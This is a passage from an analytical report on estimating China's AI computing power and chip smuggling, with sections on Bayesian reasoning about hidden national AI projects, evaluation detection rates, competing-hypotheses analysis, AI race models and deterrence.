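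The narrowing is harder to justify. The combined range starts at 290,000, although the two models' own ranges start at 180,000 and 230,000. Averaging tends to reduce error when two estimates make unrelated mistakes, but these two could easily be wrong for the same reason, such as exaggerated news reports. A more cautious method would assume that either model might be right and draw each value from one or the other. That would put the median between 530,000 and 700,000, the bottom of the range between 180,000 and 230,000, and the top between 1.6 and 2.3 million.

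### Estimates that share their inputs

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* made another estimate shortly before Epoch AI's. ChinaTalk is a publication about China and technology. Epoch AI compared the medians, in H100e:

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 | no estimate | no estimate |
| ChinaTalk | no estimate | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

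ChinaTalk takes the 2024 part of its two-year total from Grunewald and Fist's estimate of 140,000 chips and counts each chip as one H100e. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to 103,000 H100e because many of the chips were older and slower.

Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100 equivalents but only about 23% higher in chip count, so much of the disagreement is about which chips smugglers brought in. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newest generation, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

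Each median is well inside the other two estimates' ranges, but the three estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk reused Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI reused their figures for sellers and sales. Both also relied on the same *Financial Times* report and Supermicro indictment. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged how much a typical seller sells, the error would affect all three estimates.

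The Supermicro indictment led ChinaTalk to raise the lowest amount of smuggling it considered possible. Its median estimate for 2025 rose by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

A new case shouldn't automatically raise an estimate that already includes undetected smuggling. If an analyst thinks smugglers moved 240,000 H100e and investigators have found 40,000 of them, finding another 50,000 could leave the total unchanged and reduce the undiscovered amount from 200,000 to 150,000. But a single case as large as Supermicro's is evidence that very large operations exist, so an analyst who had thought them unlikely should raise the total. The size of ChinaTalk's revision suggests that its earlier range gave too little weight to such operations.

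### China's total computing power

ChinaTalk also estimated all the AI computing power available to Chinese users, by adding up four sources:

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
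| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Company accounts make the legal imports easy to estimate. The largest source is remote use, which means renting or owning computing power in other countries, and American rules generally allow it. It is also the most uncertain source. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese customers, and none would say.

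ChinaTalk's figures put smuggled chips at 16% of the total, while Epoch AI puts them at about a third. The estimates differ partly because ChinaTalk's total includes chips abroad, while Epoch AI counts only chips inside China. Excluding chips abroad raises ChinaTalk's share to 25%. The rest of the gap comes from Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling.

Measuring computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e) can also mislead. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American rules. They count as only 224,000 H100e because the H20 is slow at arithmetic, but it has a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk thinks it may be better than an H100 for running finished models. The measure could overstate the power of Chinese-made chips if they are slower than advertised. ChinaTalk's total also includes chips that have since broken.

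A large total also does not mean that one developer has a large cluster. Epoch AI notes that 660,000 H100e is comparable to what xAI had at the end of 2025. But xAI has huge sites under its own control, whereas many of the smuggled chips went to separate buyers in lots of dozens, hundreds or a few thousand. ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia would not repair a large cluster of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could.

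In a second ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino worked from demand instead, estimating how much computing power China would need for everything it does with AI. His total was also about 2.8 million H100e. According to ChinaTalk, the two researchers compared notes only after they had finished, and the match suggested they might be "on the right track".

Such a close match is partly luck. If both estimates were as uncertain as ChinaTalk's supply-side range and their errors were unrelated, they would fall within 5% of each other only about 9% of the time. Even then, combining them would still leave a range of 2 to 4 million. ChinaTalk's later *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives the result more loosely, as roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million.

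The two methods are more independent than the smuggling estimates, since one counts chips and the other counts uses. But both researchers wrote for the same publication and probably knew the same published estimates of China's computing power. Corvino also had to choose many numbers by judgment. For the largest category of computing used to run finished models, he assumed that Chinese businesses use AI through programming interfaces at about 40% of the American level, though companies in both countries disclose little about this. He didn't know how much computing power surveillance and recommendation systems need, and says he may have missed some uses. With so many numbers to choose, a researcher can easily stop revising once the total looks reasonable, even without seeing a colleague's answer.

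Outside figures provide a better test of Corvino's total. The Chinese government says AI systems in China process 140 trillion tokens a day, and a ChinaTalk reader calculated that this would take 7.3 million H100e. That is 2.6 times Corvino's total, but the calculation assumes that each H100e handles only about 220 tokens a second. At an average of 580, the same traffic would take 2.8 million H100e, which is about Corvino's total. Because the speed depends on the model, the official figure is of little use unless we know which models produced the tokens.

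Another reader quoted an official speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). An H100 can do about two petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic and one in 16-bit, which is more precise. The speech's figure is therefore equal to about 800,000 H100e if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, or 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit. ChinaTalk estimates that the chips inside China amount to 1.8 million H100e, or 1.4 million without smuggled ones. The official figure supports that estimate if the speech meant 16-bit arithmetic, but would suggest the estimate is much too high if the speech meant 8-bit.

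### What a secret project could gather

The AI Futures Project estimated how much computing power a government could hide while breaking Plan A, the project's proposed deal between the United States and China. In a supplement published in July 2026, the project assumed that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States enforced the rules competently. It estimated with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating.

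With about 20 million H100e in the world, that range would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate of past smuggling is far higher, at about 3% of the world's total. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI counts everything smuggled over two years under weak enforcement, including chips that investigators already know about, while the AI Futures Project counts only what could stay hidden under much stricter enforcement. The AI Futures Project's figure would therefore be a poor guide to what China could hide today.

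The project argues that a secret effort of this size would progress slowly. In one version of its scenario, the hidden effort has about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research, giving open research 200 times as much computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project calculated that even with 1.5% of the world's existing chips, a hidden effort would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.

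That calculation depends heavily on how many ideas the hidden project could take from everyone else. With research as open as Plan A proposes, a secret team could read about new methods as soon as others found them. If better algorithms tripled the output of each chip every year, 500,000 H100e would do the work of 13.5 million after three years. For this reason, the AI Futures Project wants progress under the deal to come mainly from adding chips, which a hidden project can't copy.

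One reader objected that the absolute amount of computing power in a hidden project matters more than its share of the world's total. He gave the supplement's median as 1.5 million H100e and assumed that a human brain performs about one petaflop, which would mean the hidden chips could match more than a million brains. Nobody knows how to turn chips into the equivalent of human researchers at that rate, so the comparison doesn't show that such a project would succeed. Still, a percentage is an incomplete measure of the danger, because a government can infer from a small share that a rival probably won't overtake it, but not that the rival can't build something dangerous.

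Other responses to Plan A add little evidence about the size of a hidden project. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says little about the estimate. It objects that the plan gives the two governments no procedure for settling disputes, and expresses doubt that China would think it needed such a deal.

The AI Futures Project says that members of its team had different intuitions about secret projects and that further work could greatly improve the estimate. A hidden stock would matter more if everyone else kept less computing power. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would add little to a rival's power in a world with 200 million chips, but could give it a large advantage if other countries had dismantled theirs.

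## Revising an estimate when evidence is missing or withheld

Chip smuggling leaves evidence that can be counted, such as indictments and missing shipments. An analyst looking for a rival's hidden project more often finds nothing, or only what the rival has chosen to show. Bayes' rule still applies, but she has to estimate how likely she would be to find so little if the project existed.

### What finding nothing is worth

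Let p be the probability, before a search, that a hidden project exists, and let d be the detection probability. If the search finds nothing:

new probability = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the chance that a project exists and the search missed it. The denominator adds the chance that no project exists. If the starting probability is 10% and the search has a 50% chance each year of detecting an existing project, one year without a detection lowers the estimate to 5.3% and a second lowers it to 2.7%.

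A project that escaped notice for a year is probably one of the harder ones to find, but the second year's figure was calculated as if it were as easy to find as any other. Suppose half of all possible projects are easy to find and half are hard, and analysts have a 90% chance each year of finding an easy one and a 10% chance of finding a hard one. The average is still 50%, so the first silent year has the same effect as before. But nine in ten of the projects still undetected after that year are hard ones, so the chance of finding any given undetected project in the second year is only 18%.

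| Silent years | All projects found at 50% a year | Half at 90%, half at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.9% |

The right-hand column also applies if all projects are equally easy to find but the analyst doesn't know whether the rate is 90% or 10%.

Repeated satellite searches have this problem when they cover the same places. In the earlier satellite example, analysts had a 67% chance of noticing a large site, mainly because they could examine only 70% of the possible places. If such a search finds nothing, it lowers a 10% estimate to 3.6%. A second unsuccessful search, covering a new 70% chosen at random, would lower it to 1.2%. Searching the same places again would lower it only to 3.2%, because a site missed the first time is very likely somewhere the analysts didn't look. Money for a second search is usually better spent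 on a different method.

If a fifth of possible projects would escape every available detection method, the estimate can never fall below about 2%, no matter how long searches find nothing. A search that finds nothing also becomes weaker evidence over time, because a rival can start a project afterward. If there is a 2% chance of a new project each year and an annual search has a 50% chance of detecting an existing one, the estimate eventually falls to about 2% after each search and rises back to 4% before the next.

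### Several reports from one source

Suppose three news outlets report that a rival has a secret data centre. The analyst thinks each outlet would run such a story 60% of the time if the site existed and 20% of the time if it didn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If the outlets have separate sources, she can multiply the ratios to get 27, which raises a 10% estimate to 75%. If all three relied on the same official, she has only one piece of evidence with a ratio of 3, and her estimate should rise to 25%.

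Often she won't know which is true, but even a small chance of a shared source matters:

| Chance that the outlets share one source | Combined likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 75% |
| 10% | 9.4 | 51% |
| 50% | 3.9 | 30% |
| 100% | 3 | 25% |

Three outlets with separate sources would all be wrong only 0.8% of the time, while three outlets relying on the same official would all be wrong 20% of the time. When all three stories are false, a shared source is therefore the most likely explanation, even if shared sources are uncommon.

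The general rule is to multiply the first report's ratio by the ratio of the second *given the first*. A copied report has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the estimate unchanged. Treating such reports as independent can badly overstate the evidence. For example, interviews with the Iraqi defector Curveball produced roughly 100 reports. If an analyst had given each one a ratio of 1.1 and multiplied them, she would have reached a combined ratio of nearly 14,000 from a single source.

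Failures to find evidence can also rely on the same source. If three agencies find nothing in the same satellite images, their findings amount to little more than one search.

### When the rival chooses what to show

A rival that could easily prove its strength but doesn't may be weak. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this argument in 1981 for sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

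Suppose AI companies' abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each company can prove its ability at no cost, and each wants outsiders to think highly of it. If they all stayed silent, outsiders would assume each company was at the average, 50, so every company above 50 would publish its results. Outsiders would then assume that a silent company was at about 25, so every company above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the weakest company has nothing to gain by publishing, so outsiders would infer that a silent company is weak.

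This breaks down when disclosure harms the company. If the harm from publishing is equivalent to 10 points, perhaps because it gives away methods, companies below 20 do better by staying silent. If the harm is equivalent to 30 points, the cut-off rises to 60, and a silent company could be above average. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that merely demonstrating that something is possible can also harm a company by drawing in more competitors.

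The argument also fails if the rival wants to look weak. South Africa pursued nuclear weapons from 1971 and put secrecy ahead of speed. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it stored its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. When it refused to let international inspectors see its reactors, the United States became suspicious and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it, but other countries didn't realise how far the programme had got.

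A weak rival can't easily distinguish itself from a strong one that is pretending to be weak, because a country can prove that it has a weapon by testing it but can hardly prove that it has none. Suppose an analyst thinks a rival is equally likely to be strong or weak, and then takes into account that it has stayed silent. If every strong rival would have shown its strength, she can conclude that this one is weak. If only half would have, there is still a 33% chance that it is strong, and if only one in ten would have, the chance is 47%. The share that would have shown its strength is equivalent to the detection probability in a search.

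Some rivals want to look stronger than they are, as Khrushchev did when he claimed in October 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues say he hoped to discourage the Americans from competing, but the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Grossman and Milgrom's argument covers only claims that outsiders can check, and they couldn't check this one. Khrushchev offered no proof, but he would have had a reason to withhold it even if the claim were true, because showing off a missile site would have helped an enemy target it.

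Even genuine results can mislead if the rival picks which ones to publish. Suppose a company runs ten equally good tests of a model, and the scores vary randomly around the model's true ability with a standard deviation of 2 ECI points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average, which is equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. An analyst can correct for this if they know the company ran ten tests, but can't work out how much to subtract if they see only the published score.

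### How far tests lag behind ability

A rival that hides nothing can still be ahead of outsiders' estimates, because a test can reveal only the abilities it covers. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this gap mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale from 0 to 10 and assume that tests sometimes miss an ability but never report one that isn't there. In the model, outsiders' estimate is the highest level any test has found, so it can be too low but never too high.

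The model's main quantity is test sensitivity, k, which is the rate at which tests pick up abilities at each level of danger. If k is the same at every level:

chance that tests find nothing above level a = e^(−k × (true level − a))

When a system is high on the scale, the estimate is on average about 1/k levels too low, where k is the sensitivity. The shortfall is about half a level when k is 2 and two levels when k is 0.5.

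Suppose AI ability rises by one level per time step until it reaches 10, and a government wants to know when it passes level 5. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the tests have an 8% chance of never revealing the crossing. When they do reveal it, the average delay is about 1.5 steps. At a sensitivity of 2, the average delay is 0.5 steps, and the tests almost never miss the crossing.

Bova and colleagues then let sensitivity fall to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators lacked the money for harder tests. This raises the chance of missing the crossing from 8% to about 40%. The average delay, however, falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because it includes only crossings that are eventually detected, so an official who judged the tests by average delay would think they had improved.

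A gap in the tests can also create an apparent jump. If ability rises by one level a year and there are no tests between levels 4 and 7, outsiders will see about three years of flat results followed by a leap. This would not count as a jump under AI Impacts' formula, but officials who had mistaken the flat results for a slowdown would still be surprised.

Competition between companies could produce such gaps. In one of Bova and colleagues' simulations, commercial pressure reduces spending on new tests. Tests from the early years keep the estimates accurate for a while, but the error increases quickly once the models become too capable for those tests to measure. Estimates that have been accurate in the past may therefore no longer be reliable. METR's task set has already reached a similar limit.

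An analyst can correct the estimate by treating the highest ability found as a minimum. If tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 have found abilities up to level 4, an analyst with no other information should expect the true level to be about 6, with roughly a 10% chance that it is above 8.6. These numbers are only illustrations. Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and that analysts can't yet tell from real evaluations how sensitive the tests are. Real tests can also raise false alarms, which the model rules out.

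### Comparing explanations

Analysts can also go wrong by testing only the explanation they already favour. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a well-known remedy, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). His book for the CIA, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, is based on articles he wrote for the agency between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he sets out the method in eight steps and calls it "surprisingly effective" and "proven".

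The analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. She marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, then ranks the explanations from least to most evidence against them, ignoring evidence in favour.

Ignoring evidence that supports a hypothesis can give the wrong answer. Suppose an analyst has five independent findings about a rival. Four of them, such as an unusual chip order, are each twice as likely if the rival has a hidden project. The fifth, an offer to admit inspectors, is half as likely. By Bayes' rule, the findings together multiply the odds of a hidden project by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 ÷ 2, or 8, which raises a 50% probability to 89%. In an ACH grid, the first four findings don't affect the ranking because they are consistent with a hidden project but don't contradict its absence. Only the offer of inspections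 counts, so "no hidden project" ranks first.

ACH also leaves out the base rate. Dhami et al. (2019) note that its results will diverge from Bayes' rule when the explanations start out with very different probabilities. This is normal in a search for hidden sites, where almost none of the candidates is a hidden site.

A 2004 US law, passed after the intelligence failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq, required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques. Many analysts now learn one of these, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in training. Six experiments have tested ACH. Together they show little or no overall benefit and possibly some harm, although several had few participants.

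In one of the better experiments, researchers randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two groups and trained one group in ACH. Both groups then used 12 clues to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained person belonged to. The ACH group's probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent with one another. But most of that group ignored the rule about counting only contrary evidence, and 80% of the untrained group drew up a similar grid. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of training people in ACH than about the effect of following it exactly.

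*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, criticises Heuer and his later co-author Randolph Pherson for blaming failures on psychological bias while overlooking errors of logic. The criticism fits ACH well, because the method introduces such an error by discarding favourable evidence. ACH is useful for getting analysts to ask what each explanation would lead them to expect. Putting a number on each answer gives them the likelihood ratios for Bayes' rule.

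Simple arithmetic has a better record than the grid. Researchers have made people's judgments more accurate by adjusting probabilities so that they add up to 100%, and by averaging several people's answers. If an analyst gives three mutually exclusive explanations probabilities of 60%, 40% and 20%, which total 120%, dividing each by 1.2 gives 50%, 33% and 17%.

### How sure to be before acting

An estimate doesn't settle what to do, because a false alarm and a missed warning rarely cost the same. If C is the cost of acting when there is no hidden project, and B is the net benefit of acting when there is one, acting is worthwhile when:

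probability of a project > C ÷ (B + C)

An assumption about detection rates can change a decision. If the benefit is 24 times the harm from a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 4%. In the earlier example of two silent years, an analyst who thought all projects were equally easy to find would put the probability at 2.7% and recommend doing nothing, while one who allowed for some being harder to find would put it at 4.4% and recommend acting.

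B should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If acting would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the benefit falls from 24 to 2.4 times the cost, and the threshold rises from 4% to 29%. A government therefore can't justify a response that would do little to stop a hidden project just by calling the project catastrophic.

Each response to suspected concealed progress needs its own probability threshold. Ordering more satellite images costs little if the suspicion is wrong, so a probability of 1% might justify it. A crash programme to catch up could waste enormous sums and provoke the rival into starting its own, so it needs much stronger evidence. Governments can often begin with a cheap response and use what they learn to decide whether to proceed with an expensive one.

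### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Better information about a rival can make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

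How much risk the teams take depends on their enmity and on how widely capability varies. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and a higher μ makes skill matter more compared with cutting corners.

For two teams, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' report give these chances of disaster:

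| Enmity | μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, full information makes the race more dangerous because close competitors know that they are close. At an enmity of 1, the team behind loses nothing by dropping all its precautions, so the leader can stay in front only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team will usually be careful, and the winner takes large risks only when both teams are weak.

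The effect reverses in the bottom row, where enmity and μ are lower, and the race is safer when both teams know their relative positions. In both rows, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but it is much less realistic for companies that test their models constantly.

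Their model also leaves no room for luck, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add it with this formula:

chance of winning = e^(m × own score) ÷ [e^(m × own score) + e^(m × rival's score)]

The parameter m measures the race's decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, a team's chance of winning is 52% if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. In the paper's main example, which has high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. In a less decisive race, cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning too little to be worth the risk, and information mainly shows some competitors that they are too far behind to bother racing.

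It isn't clear which kind of race AI is. Companies can predict fairly well how adding computing power will reduce a model's loss, which suggests high decisiveness. If success depends on an idea nobody has had yet, luck matters more and openness looks safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race to illustrate the danger of public information. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then made it a priority and launched a satellite within four months. But other cases favour openness. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one, and the false belief in a missile gap made the United States build missiles faster. Both models assume that competitors start with accurate ideas about how capable rivals tend to be.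 In these two cases they didn't, so the models probably understate the value of good information.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes trust harder to build, and competitors who don't trust each other will struggle to agree on precautions. An agreement could lower the risk more than ignorance would, but neither of the main models allows for one.

### Deterrence that depends on detection

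Deterrence gives governments a reason to want more information. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project, which gives every state a reason not to try. They argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

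The threat works only if a state expects its rivals to notice in time. Suppose a secret project would bring a gain of G if nobody detected it and a loss of L if rivals found and disabled it. The state has no reason to try when:

detection probability > G ÷ (G + L)

To deter a project, rivals need a detection probability above 50% if the gain and loss are equal, and above 83% if the gain is five times the loss. The 83% threshold is well above the 67% in the satellite example. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the prize as lasting dominance over every other state, which is worth far more than a few data centres. If they are right about the stakes, deterrence needs either near-certain detection or a much heavier penalty than the loss of the project.

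Detection also has to come before the project succeeds. A data centre takes years to build, but a model can improve greatly within weeks, and estimates based on tests may lag behind it. A state that relied on those estimates could act too late, but acting on weaker evidence would risk sabotaging a data centre that was only serving customers and provoking retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that "rumors alone can spark fears" of a rival's intentions. They want states to combine espionage with agreed inspections, and to make clear in advance which projects they would consider threatening.

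More transparency would strengthen deterrence, but in the race models it could also encourage close competitors to cut corners. One possible solution is to share only the information that deterrence needs. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Scher, suggest using AI inspectors that would report only whether a site complied with agreed limits, though they call the idea speculative. A rival would learn that nobody was making a secret bid for dominance without learning how narrow the leader's advantage was. But the inspectors would have to see every site that mattered, including any undeclared ones.
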